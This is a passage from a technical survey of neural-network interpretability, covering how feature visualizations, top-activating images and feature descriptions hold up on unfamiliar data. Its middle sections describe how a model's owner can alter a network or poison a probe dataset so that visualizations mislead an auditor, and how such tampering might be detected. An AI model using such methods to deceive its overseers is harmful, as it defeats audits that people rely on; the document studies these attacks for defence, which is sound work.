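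NetDissect has the same weakness, since it marks a fixed share of positions whether the activations there are high or low. Ranking the features that respond to one image has it too, because some features always come first, even if none fits the image well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) took the most active autoencoder features in each layer of a vision transformer and used another model to judge whether their labels fitted the image. The labels fitted less often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and the difference was larger in later layers.

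An easy way to reduce this problem is to print each image's activation beside it, along with the unit's highest activation on a reference dataset. Readers could then see that the rippled sand barely excites the unit.

### Comparing two datasets side by side

Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, built a tool for this kind of comparison. For every unit in a chosen layer, it shows the top images from familiar data next to the top images from shifted data. It also reports a peak-activation ratio:

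$$R = \frac{\max_{x \in D_{\text{shifted}}} f(x)}{\max_{x \in D_{\text{familiar}}} f(x)}$$

One experiment used the layer before the output of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The shifted data came from ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. Another experiment used a small network trained on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, so that all the fives were pink, for example. The shifted version assigned the same colours to different digits. The table shows three units from each network.

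| Unit | Top images, familiar data | Top images, shifted data | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 7 | Animals or birds in water | Birds in water | 61.4% |
| ImageNet, 15 | Ancient buildings | Ancient buildings | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, 30 | Hourglasses and similar objects | Similar objects, some animal body parts | 81.6% |
| Digits, 2 | Pink fives | Digits of the same shape | 71.3% |
| Digits, 4 | Green zeros | Other digits, same colour | 91% |
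| Digits, 34 | Pink fives | Other digits, same colour | 83.5% |

The three ImageNet units kept their apparent meaning on drawings, which suggests they do not depend on colour. This is encouraging for top-activating photographs, because the drawings differ greatly from the familiar data. But Sarkar and colleagues judged the themes by eye, and the match for unit 30 is loose, since its top drawings include parts of animals. Three units also give little evidence of how often meanings survive across the layer's 512 units.

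On the familiar digits, the top images for units 2 and 34 had the same theme, pink fives. Those images couldn't distinguish the two units because colour and shape always went together. The recoloured digits showed that unit 2 follows the shape and unit 34 follows the colour. The misleading companion attribute was therefore colour for unit 2 and shape for unit 34.

The peak ratio would not have done so. The two colour units switched to other digits, yet their ratios were higher than that of the shape unit, which stayed with the same digit. A researcher who took a high ratio as a sign that the meaning had held would have trusted the wrong units. The ratio measures only whether the shifted data contain something that excites the unit about as strongly as the familiar data did. The shifted data still contain the colours, so the colour units had high ratios even though the descriptions "five"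 and "zero" no longer fit them.

A low ratio is more useful as a warning. When Sarkar and colleagues gave the digits entirely new colours, one unit's peak activation fell to 23.4 per cent of its value on the familiar data, so its top images among the recoloured digits deserve little weight. But a low ratio does not always mean that the theme has changed. On drawings, the peak activation of the unit for animals in water was only 61.4 per cent of its familiar value, but its top images still showed birds in water.

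Ratios can also exceed 100 per cent, and one ResNet-18 unit reached 110 per cent on ImageNetV2. In the invented example, adding full-strength watermarks to data that had none would give a ratio of 225 per cent, and removing them would give 44 per cent. A ratio far above 100 per cent therefore suggests that the familiar data lacked a strong trigger. A small excess may mean nothing, because each peak depends on a single image.

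Sarkar and colleagues also computed two scores from each unit's average activation on every class. The novelty score subtracts the highest class average on the shifted data from the highest on the familiar data. They kept only positive differences, so the score can register a trigger that has disappeared but not a stronger one that has appeared. It would ignore the watermark unit when the watermarks arrive. The spurious score is

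$$1 - |\rho|$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of class averages. A high score means that the unit ranks the classes differently on the shifted data. Taking the absolute value causes a problem here too. If the shifted data exactly reversed the ranking of the classes, $\rho$ would be $-1$ and the score would be 0, the same as for a unit that had not changed at all.

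The scores on the ImageNet variants were mostly as expected. ImageNetV2 scored low on both novelty and spuriousness. Drawings had medium novelty and high spuriousness, while photographs redrawn in painting styles had higher novelty and somewhat lower spuriousness. A separate test used CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Both scores were low, although the network's accuracy was about 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Sarkar and colleagues attribute much of that drop to wrong labels and difficult images. A drop in accuracy on new data is therefore not a reliable sign that the top images have changed.

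### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

Another dataset can always contain a new trigger, which raises the question of whether a better search could rule this out. Geirhos and colleagues considered the ideal case, in which a researcher knows which of all possible images excite the unit most and least, and asked how well anyone could then predict the unit's response to another image.

In this setting, an image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the unit is a function $f$ whose output is also between 0 and 1. The visualization provides the input $x_{\max}$ with the highest activation, the input $x_{\min}$ with the lowest, and their activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A decoder is any rule, human or automatic, that turns these into a prediction for every possible image.

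One very simple decoder always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Because the activation has to lie between them, this prediction is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

It also ignores everything in the two images. The first theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which the decoder is wrong by at least this much on some image. The theorem holds for functions in general, and still holds if the researcher knows that $f$ is a neural network, came from minimising an average error on some data, consists of flat pieces, or never decreases as its inputs increase.

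The proof is short for an image with a single pixel. Suppose $x_{\min}$ is to the left of $x_{\max}$. One unit stays at $f_{\min}$ until halfway between them, then climbs steadily to $f_{\max}$ at $x_{\max}$. The other climbs steadily from $f_{\min}$ at $x_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$ at the halfway point and stays there. Both units have the same visualization, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both. At the halfway point, one unit is at $f_{\min}$ and the other is at $f_{\max}$, so the prediction for at least one of them must be off by at least half of $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$.

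The second theorem covers an easier task, predicting only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. By the same construction, no decoder can guarantee a correct answer for every image, even for convex functions, which curve only upwards. Convexity helps a little in predicting the activation itself, but the error bound a decoder can guarantee is still at least a quarter of the range.

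These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that people must fail on actual networks. People did better than chance with synthetic images in the standard two-photograph task. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a decoder can work for some units. But a unit for which it fails can have the same visualization, and they know of no way to tell in advance which units it works for. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily represent. It is an open question whether ordinary training on ImageNet tends to avoid them, and the answer would matter more in practice than the theorems do.

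### Why more photographs do not close the gap

Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to top-activating natural images, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten peaks and still behave very differently nearby. This holds even if a researcher records the activation of every image in the dataset, not just the top nine, though the argument is slightly different.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the images in the dataset and $z$ any image that is not among them. There are finitely many images, so some distance $r$ is smaller than the distance from $z$ to the nearest one. Here the distance $\lVert x - z \rVert$ is the largest difference between the two images at any pixel. Now choose any activation $v$ and define

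$$g(x) = f(x) + \big(v - f(z)\big)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert x - z \rVert}{r}\right)$$

The added term is a narrow tent centred on $z$. It reaches its full height at $z$, so $g(z) = v$. It is zero at every image in the dataset, so $g$ and $f$ have the same $n$ activations, and therefore the same ranking and top nine. The tent is made of flat pieces, which a large enough network can reproduce exactly, so if $f$ is a network of the usual kind, $g$ is too.

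The dataset is therefore consistent with any activation on $z$. Adding $z$ to the dataset shows the activation on that image, but the same argument applies to every image still outside it. Training is unlikely to change a unit's activation around just one particular photograph by accident, but differences across a broader class of images are common. For example, a unit that responds to both stripes and watermarks can match a pure stripe detector on every photograph without a watermark. Someone who can edit the network can also create such a difference on purpose.

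### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Guarantees about new images require knowing more about the unit or about those images. The strongest useful assumption about the unit is that it is affine, meaning its activation is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If the input is a single pixel value, the maximum and minimum determine the unit, as two points determine a line. With more pixel values they may not, but $d + 1$ suitably varied images do, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,529 images. Few units in an image network are affine apart from those in the first layer before its nonlinearity, and a researcher can read the weights of affine units directly.

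A weaker assumption limits how fast the activation can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of images. A researcher who knows $L$ can say that images close to a top-activating photograph also have high activations. But Geirhos and colleagues show that both impossibility results still hold if

$$L \ge \frac{2\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})}{\lVert x_{\max} - x_{\min} \rVert}$$

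so $L$ must be less than twice the average slope between the two extremes. Adversarial images, in which changes too small to see alter a network's answer, suggest that ordinary classifiers are far from meeting this condition.

Even with the smallest possible $L$, the guarantee covers only near-copies of the top images, not other pictures of the same thing. Suppose the unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1. No two images are more than 1 apart, so $L$ must be at least 1. With $L = 1$, an image is guaranteed to activate the unit above 0.5 only if it differs from a photograph with activation 1 by less than half the brightness range at every pixel. Two unrelated photographs are almost never that close, and shifting a high-contrast photograph by a few pixels can be enough to break the condition.

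Assumptions about the data are more practical. Suppose the $N$ images in the probe dataset are independent draws from a source, and none produces an activation above $a$. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most $3/N$ of all images from that source would do so, which is 0.006 per cent for 50,000 images. In the invented example, a researcher who had seen no activation above 4 could rightly conclude that such activations are very rare in that source.

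Part of this guarantee still holds for a new source if it overlaps enough with the old one. If the new source is at most $B$ times as likely as the old one to produce any given kind of image, at most $3B/N$ of its images activate the unit above $a$. With $B = 100$, the limit rises to 0.6 per cent, which may still be useful. But if the new source produces images with watermarks and the old one never did, no value of $B$ is large enough, and the 50,000 photographs give no limit on how often the unit's activation exceeds 4.

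## Detecting altered visualizations on familiar and unfamiliar data

Someone with access to a model can change it so that a feature's visualization misleads while the feature responds to natural images much as before. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualizations. They don't know whether anyone will do this, and they altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. But other researchers have proposed using feature visualization to audit models, so it matters whether an auditor could notice such a change.

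An obvious way to check for an altered visualization is to compare it with the feature's top-activating natural images. This kind of alteration hardly changes the feature's response to photographs, so it is hard to notice in ordinary use, and the top photographs should still show what the feature responds to. If the visualization shows something else, the auditor has reason to suspect that it was altered.

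### The test on two altered features

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) tried this test on two features. The first is the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose visualization they had altered to resemble a Dalmatian. The second is a direction for "assault rifle" in a version of CLIP that they had turned into a weapon detector. They had altered this direction's visualization to show a gentoo penguin.

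An auditor would run the test as follows:

1. Run a collection of photographs through the model and rank them by the feature's activation.
2. Look at the photographs near the top and decide what they have in common.
3. Compare that with the feature's visualization.

For the spider feature, Bareeva and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation images. For the rifle feature, they added 40 photographs of assault rifles and 40 of gentoo penguins from Wikimedia Commons. Each collection therefore contained clear examples of what the feature responds to and of what its altered visualization shows.

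They also ranked the same photographs with the unaltered models and measured how much the two top-100 lists overlapped. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 share $s$ images, then

$$J = \frac{s}{200 - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{200J}{1+J}$$

| Feature | Altered visualization | Jaccard coefficient | Images shared, out of 100 | Top-100 images that match the altered visualization |
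|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | Gentoo penguin | 0.84 | about 91 | None |
| Wolf spider | Dalmatian | 0.56 | about 72 | One, in first place |

Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 images would usually share none, so both overlaps are large compared with chance. The top nine photographs also still conveyed the same meaning in both cases. An auditor who compared the rifle feature's photographs with a picture of a penguin would almost certainly notice the mismatch.

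The spider feature is a harder case because the photograph that activated it most showed a Dalmatian, which agreed with the altered visualization. An auditor who checked only that photograph would have seen no discrepancy. The rest of the list, with its many spiders, reveals the problem, but a polysemantic unit whose visualization was not altered could also produce such a list.

In additional tests, Bareeva and colleagues found that an alteration can substantially change which images rank highest, but sampling more broadly from the top of the ranking often recovers the original concept. Auditors should therefore look well beyond the top nine images, for example with the block method of Bykov and colleagues.

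### Overlap is not a detection rate

The figures of 0.84 and 0.56 measure whether a feature's top photographs stayed the same, which they must for the test to work. Bareeva and colleagues expected the photographs to stay similar because they had designed the alteration to preserve activations on training images. If the photographs had changed in meaning, the feature would probably have lost its original function, and the photographs could no longer reveal it.

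An auditor can rarely compute the overlap, because it requires the unaltered model. With that model, the auditor could also compare the two visualizations directly. Usually, the auditor has only one model, one visualization and a set of photographs, and has to judge whether the visualization and the photographs indicate the same feature.

Nobody has measured how accurate that judgement is. Bareeva and colleagues did not ask people to pick out altered features from a mix of altered and unaltered ones, so they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Even if both features count as detections, the evidence is weak, because a test that detects only 22 per cent of altered features would still detect two out of two about 5 per cent of the time.

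The lower overlap for the spider feature is also hard to interpret. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of wolf spiders, so at least half of any top 100 must show something else. Many of these images may have nearly equal activations, so small changes to the network could reorder them without changing what the feature responds to. A network retrained slightly for an innocent reason would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

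### Unfamiliar photographs

All of this concerns familiar data. ImageNet's validation images are about as close to an ImageNet classifier's training data as new photographs can be. CLIP's training images are not public, so outsiders can't tell how familiar the rifle feature's test images were. But those test images came from ImageNet and Wikimedia Commons, and Bareeva and colleagues had used other photographs from the same sources to keep the altered model's behaviour steady.

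Bareeva and colleagues state that their detection method "may degrade on out-of-distribution inputs", citing the BERT study, in which neurons had different themes in different collections of text. They did not measure the effect, and no later study appears to have done so. The BERT study makes the concern plausible, but it did not test images or altered models.

The test could fail on unfamiliar data in two ways. An altered feature might respond to unfamiliar photographs differently from the original, because whoever altered it preserved its behaviour only on familiar ones. Or it might respond as the original would, but its top photographs might be misleading because of what the unfamiliar collection contains.

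Geirhos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the first possibility. They compared the predictions of two kinds of altered network with those of the originals on ImageNet-V2 and the less familiar NINCO. One kind matched the original on all 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs and all 5,878 NINCO photographs. The other matched it on 99.52 per cent of ImageNet-V2, about the same as on ImageNet itself, and on 98.62 per cent of NINCO.

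This is encouraging, but predictions are a coarse measure, because a feature's activation can change considerably without changing which class gets the highest score. The second kind of network also changed its prediction on 81 NINCO photographs, and only nine photographs are needed to replace a feature's entire top nine. Geirhos and colleagues did not compare top images on either collection.

### The effect of slight noise

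The closest measurement for the second possibility used a much milder change to the data. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to every image in a probe dataset and checked whether the units' descriptions changed. They used NetDissect and MILAN, which writes a short description of a unit from its top-activating images. The network was a VGG16, an older classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and even the strongest noise did not visibly change the images. The table gives results for the last convolutional layer.

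| Standard deviation of the noise | Units with a changed NetDissect label | Units with a changed MILAN description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Deeper layers were more sensitive to noise. At the highest noise level, under 1 per cent of NetDissect labels changed in a layer near the middle of the network, compared with nearly 18 per cent in the last convolutional layer. This is awkward for auditors because deeper layers tend to respond to recognisable objects, such as spiders and rifles.

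The MILAN figures probably overstate the problem. Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a cut-off, which they chose by reading 500 pairs of descriptions. In another of their experiments, a change from "plants" to "green grass" scored well below the cut-off, though an auditor would hardly treat that as a different concept. But even if only a quarter of the changes at the highest noise level were real, noise that nobody can see would still have given about one unit in ten a new description. Switching from ImageNet photographs to thermal images or drawings changes the input far more than this noise does.

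### Missing labels and missing concepts

Bareeva and colleagues also acknowledge that their test relies on labelled data. A person can recognise spiders in nine photographs without labels, but checking thousands of features this way is slow, so an auditor would want labels to automate the work. Labels matter even more for specialised images, because few auditors could say what nine chest X-rays have in common.

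Labels also help ensure that the collection contains the right images. Bareeva and colleagues had hidden a rifle feature, so they knew to add photographs of rifles. An auditor who sees only the penguin has no reason to add them. On a collection without rifles, the feature's top photographs might show power drills and tripods. These don't match a penguin either, so the auditor would still have grounds for suspicion. But an unaltered feature can look just as odd when its concept is missing from the collection, as CLIP's Star Wars unit did on ImageNet.

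The altered visualization could also look correct if the image collection lacks the relevant concept. A Dalmatian ranked first for the spider feature even though the collection included 50 wolf spiders. In a collection of pet photographs with no spiders, more Dalmatians might fill the places below it, and the top nine images could then match the altered visualization. Nobody has tested this, but it would be worse than an ambiguous result because the auditor would have no reason to look further.

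A partial solution is to test the feature on images of what the visualization shows. If it shows a penguin, an auditor can collect photographs of penguins and check whether they activate the feature strongly. In the test on the rifle feature, none of the 40 gentoo penguin images reached the top 100. That result alone would make the visualization suspect, even to an auditor who had no idea that the feature responds to rifles. The watermark test that Bykov and colleagues ran on an honest unit worked the same way.

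The auditor still needs a standard for "strongly", such as the feature's highest activation on a familiar dataset, because penguin images could rank in the top 100 of an unsuitable collection even if they activated the feature very weakly.

### Honest features whose pictures disagree

Many features fail this test without tampering, such as the GoogLeNet unit whose photographs show baseballs and whose visualization shows stripes. A polysemantic unit may also fail if its photographs show one of its themes and its visualization shows another.

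Visualizations should disagree with top photographs more often on unfamiliar data. A visualization made without reference images depends only on the network, so it stays the same when the auditor switches to a different collection of photographs, but the top photographs may change. If a unit's top photographs show pool tables in one collection and horses in another, its visualization can't match both unless it shows both or something they share. Otherwise, the auditor would wrongly flag an unaltered visualization on at least one of the two collections.

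The scene classifier's labels on ADE20k and Pascal give a rough idea of how often this might happen. If each of the 56 per cent of units with very different labels raised a false alarm on just one of the two datasets, the average false-alarm rate would be 28 per cent. But the labels are noisy, and nobody compared these units with their visualizations, some of which may show a shape that fits both labels.

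A false alarm about tampering can still be useful. If nobody tampered with a feature's visualization, but no photograph of what it shows would activate the feature, the visualization is still misleading and the auditor should not rely on it. An auditor deciding which visualizations to trust can therefore accept many such alarms, but a regulator who intends to accuse a company of deception can't.

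### How many alarms would be correct?

Altered features are probably rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In an example with invented numbers, an auditor examines 1,000 features, 5 of them altered. On familiar data, the test flags 95 per cent of altered features and 2 per cent of honest ones. On unfamiliar data, it flags 60 per cent of the altered features and 20 per cent of the honest ones.

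If $\pi$ is the share of features that are altered, $s$ the share of altered features that the test flags and $f$ the share of honest features that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Invented example | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Altered features flagged, out of 5 | 4.75 | 3 |
| Honest features flagged, out of 995 | 19.9 | 199 |
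| Alarms in total | about 25 | 202 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 19% | 1.5% |

On familiar data, about one in five of the 25 alarms is correct, and an auditor could follow up all of them in detail. On unfamiliar data, the test raises eight times as many alarms, of which only three are correct, and misses two altered features. False alarms account for most of the deterioration. Even if the test still caught 95 per cent of altered features on unfamiliar data, its 20 per cent false-alarm rate there would mean that only 2.3 per cent of alarms were correct.

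The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct at 95 per cent sensitivity. Researchers would need to check about 600 honest features without an alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low. Even a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent may be optimistic. People's errors with honest visualizations in the two-photograph task are not false alarms, but they suggest that such visualizations often give a poor idea of a unit's top photographs.

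An auditor could repeat the test on a second collection and keep only the features flagged both times. If the errors were independent, this would help, and 92 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct at the familiar-data rates, though still only about 4 per cent at the unfamiliar-data rates. The true figures would be lower because the errors would not be independent in practice. A visualization that shows an unrecognisable pattern will disagree with the photographs in every collection.

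Checking fewer features may help more. Suppose an auditor first identifies ten features that strongly influence a suspicious decision, and one of them is altered. Then 84 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct on familiar data, and 25 per cent on unfamiliar data. If a weapon detector misses certain weapons, the auditor would start with the features that push its output towards "no weapon". The auditor must choose these features by their effect on the output, because the visualizations are still unverified.

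### Other checks and the data they need

Comparing the model with a trusted copy would solve much of the problem with unfamiliar data. Both models would rank the same photographs, so an unusual collection would affect both lists in the same way, and the auditor would need neither labels nor examples of the hidden concept. Companies that want to hide something are unlikely to provide a trusted copy, but many models start from a public network that an auditor can download. Further training also changes features that nobody has tampered with, so the auditor would have to allow for some differences.

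A different trusted network might serve as a partial substitute. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies matching neurons, called Rosetta Neurons, in separate vision models. An auditor could look for a neuron in a trusted network that matches the suspect neuron on photographs, then compare the two neurons' visualizations. Nobody appears to have tried this to detect alterations, and it would work only for neurons that have a match.

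The same paper also provides evidence on whether generated images can replace missing photographs. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, matching on generated images found about 93 per cent as many Rosetta Neurons as matching on real ones, and the two sets of neurons had an overlap of roughly 0.8. Generated images therefore seem to preserve much of how neurons respond. But the result covers many neurons and a broad range of images, so it is weak evidence about any one rare concept that an image generator may draw badly.

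An auditor can also create images to answer a specific question. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that investigates which visual attributes a classifier depends on. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores, generate new images from a text prompt and edit existing ones. For the altered rifle feature, such a program could generate penguins and rifles in similar settings and compare the activations. It would still need a reason to test rifles, most likely their presence among the top photographs.

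Generated images work less well for networks trained on unusual kinds of images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses generated images to check descriptions of neurons. On mean AR, one of its scores, the method reached 75 per cent for a network trained on satellite images and 84 per cent for one trained on everyday scenes. The generated images differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so this mismatch may not explain the whole gap. Neither network had altered visualizations.

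The layer-by-layer comparison needs photographs of whatever the unit is supposed to respond to, and nobody knows what that is for most units in the middle of a network. The comparison would also detect tampering poorly, because unaltered visualizations failed it too.

Some checks need very few images but detect little. One is to start the optimisation from a photograph instead of random noise, which takes only one image. Geirhos and colleagues tried this on one kind of altered network, and the units still produced the same misleading picture. Unusually high activations are not a reliable sign of alteration either, since visualizations usually activate unaltered units far more than photographs do.

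| Check | Images needed | What else it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare top photographs with the visualization | A collection that includes the feature's real concept | Someone who can recognise the concept | Honest features often disagree too |
| Compare top photographs in two models | Any large collection | A trusted copy of the model | Auditors seldom have the copy |
| Test photographs of what the visualization shows | Examples of that one concept | A reference activation | Doesn't reveal what the feature really responds to |
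| Test generated or edited images | None, or a few to edit | An image generator and a good guess | Weaker in unusual domains |
| Compare activations layer by layer | Photographs of the feature's known concept | A known right answer | Honest visualizations fail it |
| Start the optimisation from a photograph | One | Nothing | Failed on one kind of altered network |

Comparing the feature's activations on photographs of the visible concept with its usual activation range is probably the best option for unfamiliar data. The auditor can see which images to collect and doesn't need to know the hidden concept. This comparison should supplement the top photographs, because at least one image of the false concept can rank very high, as with the spider feature.

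Every check that uses photographs also depends on where they come from. An auditor who lacks suitable images may have to accept a probe dataset from the company under review. Srivastava and colleagues showed that deliberately altering less than 10 per cent of the probe images, in ways too small for a person to see, could change the NetDissect labels of more than 80 per cent of units in the deeper layers. In a test on one unit, such alterations lowered the network's accuracy on the probe images by less than 2 per cent, so normal accuracy doesn't prove that a dataset is unaltered. Auditors should collect at least some of the images themselves, even if these are less like the training data.

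Natural-image explanations can also be manipulated by altering the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) changed which photographs rank highest while keeping the network almost as accurate. Agreement between a visualization and its photographs is therefore weaker evidence when the model comes from someone with a reason to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues think a detector for any particular kind of alteration would be easy to build once people know about that alteration, but they expect new alterations to get around each detector.

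## Whether feature descriptions hold beyond their top examples

People often see a feature's description without seeing the top-activating images it was based on. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to study image by image, so people search the descriptions instead, for example for anything related to weapons. But nine photographs aren't enough to establish a description such as "dogs", which implies that the feature activates on every picture with a dog and on no picture without one.

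### What a description predicts

A description can be tested as a prediction about new inputs. Two rates matter most:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{input fits the description})$$

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{feature stays silent} \mid \text{input does not fit})$$

A sparse autoencoder feature fires when its activation is above zero, but for an ordinary unit, the researcher has to choose a threshold. The description should also hold at moderate activations. If a unit responds most strongly to dogs and half as strongly to carpets, the description "dogs" fits its strongest activations but not the moderate ones that carpets produce.

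Researchers usually test a description by showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the description matches them, which doesn't measure whether it holds for other images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this test measures only what they call recall, the share of highly activating inputs that fit the description.

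A description that fits a unit's top examples may not describe how the unit responds to other images. In an invented example, a collection has 50,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show dogs, and two units are both described as "dogs". Unit A fires on 200 of the dog photographs and nothing else. Unit B fires on all 1,000 dog photographs and, more weakly, on 4,000 photographs of other animals.

| | Top nine that show dogs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correlation |
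|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 9 | 20% | 100% | 0.44 |
| Unit B | 9 | 100% | 92% | 0.43 |

The description passes the usual test perfectly for both units, even though unit A does not activate for 80% of dogs and 80% of the photographs that activate unit B contain no dog. Unit B's specificity still looks high because most photographs in the collection contain no animals.

The last column combines both kinds of error in one number. If $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the image fits the description and 0 when it does not, the correlation over $N$ images is

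$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. The table treats each unit as simply on or off, but the formula also works with graded activations, so it takes the middle of the range into account.

### Ordinary image units over the whole range

Correlation is expensive to measure because someone has to judge whether the description fits each image. Paying three raters to judge each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per description. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, reduces the cost to $2.16.

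Most of the saving comes from choosing which images to show. A random sample of 180 would usually contain few or no examples of a rare concept. The researchers instead favoured images likely to contribute most to the correlation, which they identified using the unit's activation and a prediction from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They gave over-represented images less weight so that the estimate still describes the whole dataset.

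The rest of the saving comes from handling mistakes. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. If a concept has a prior probability $\pi$ of being in an image and each rater errs with probability $\eta$, then after three raters all say that it is there, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^3}{\pi(1-\eta)^3 + (1-\pi)\eta^3}$$

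With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, this is only 66 per cent, so the researchers also used SigLIP's prediction as the prior for each image.

The test covered descriptions of 100 units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five methods each produced one description per unit, for a total of 1,000. The table gives the average correlations.

| Method | How it chooses a description | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
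|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept to the whole range of activations | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to activations, with most weight on strong ones | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label whose images rank highest by activation | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | A language model examines top images and runs its own tests | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top images | 0.118 | 0.090 |

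These scores are low, with even the best average well below the average for the two badly described units in the invented example. The two methods that rely most on language models and top images did worst overall, though they can write far more detailed descriptions. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes their poor results partly to descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations, and partly to quality that varies more from unit to unit.

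The ranking of the methods is less certain than their low scores. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, and the scoring also used SigLIP's guesses, which may have favoured Linear Explanations. When the researchers gave every image the same prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the transformer shrank to 0.102 against 0.093, a difference that is not statistically significant. The methods also use different vocabularies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the whole range.

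Careful descriptions can also have low correlations, because rating errors lower the measured correlation and no single concept can describe a polysemantic unit well. In a separate automated test on the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.241 with one concept per unit and 0.377 with an average of between four and five. A short description of an ordinary unit may therefore predict little even if it is close to the best possible at that length.

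### Text features that miss text like their own examples

For sparse autoencoder features, the most careful measurement of sensitivity comes from text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, as follows:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate a feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled from the rest with more weight on high activations.
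2. Ask a language model to write ten new passages with the same properties.
3. Count how many of the ten activate the feature.

The procedure omits descriptions by design, because when a feature fails to fire on text that fits its description, either the feature or the description may be at fault. In early trials, a language model given both examples and an automatically written description produced new passages that were less likely to activate the feature than those it wrote from the examples alone, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

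Most features did well, with average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. But in a closer study of one of the largest autoencoders, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, and 82 of them fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Chance explains few of these cases. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.87 and was tested on ten passages, only about seven of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer.

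Poor imitations do not explain the failures either. In a blind test, people judged 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it.

One known cause of descriptions failing beyond the top examples is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, so a "mathematics" feature may not fire on algebra if a separate "algebra" feature does. The top examples of "mathematics" would still all be about mathematics, so they would not reveal the gap. The same could happen in an image model with "dog" and "husky" features.

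The averages are probably too favourable for a typical feature. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had too few examples or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 51 per cent of features in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79 per cent in the million-feature ones. The test also counts any activation above zero as a success, so it cannot show whether a description holds at moderate activations. The new passages imitate the original ones, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar text.

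### A held-out test can still flatter a description

Testing on new examples is not enough if the mix of examples is unrealistic. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give another case from text in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features of Gemma 2 2B that stand for the first letter of a word or word fragment. For each feature, they had a language model write a short rule from 30 fragments that activated the feature and 30 that did not.

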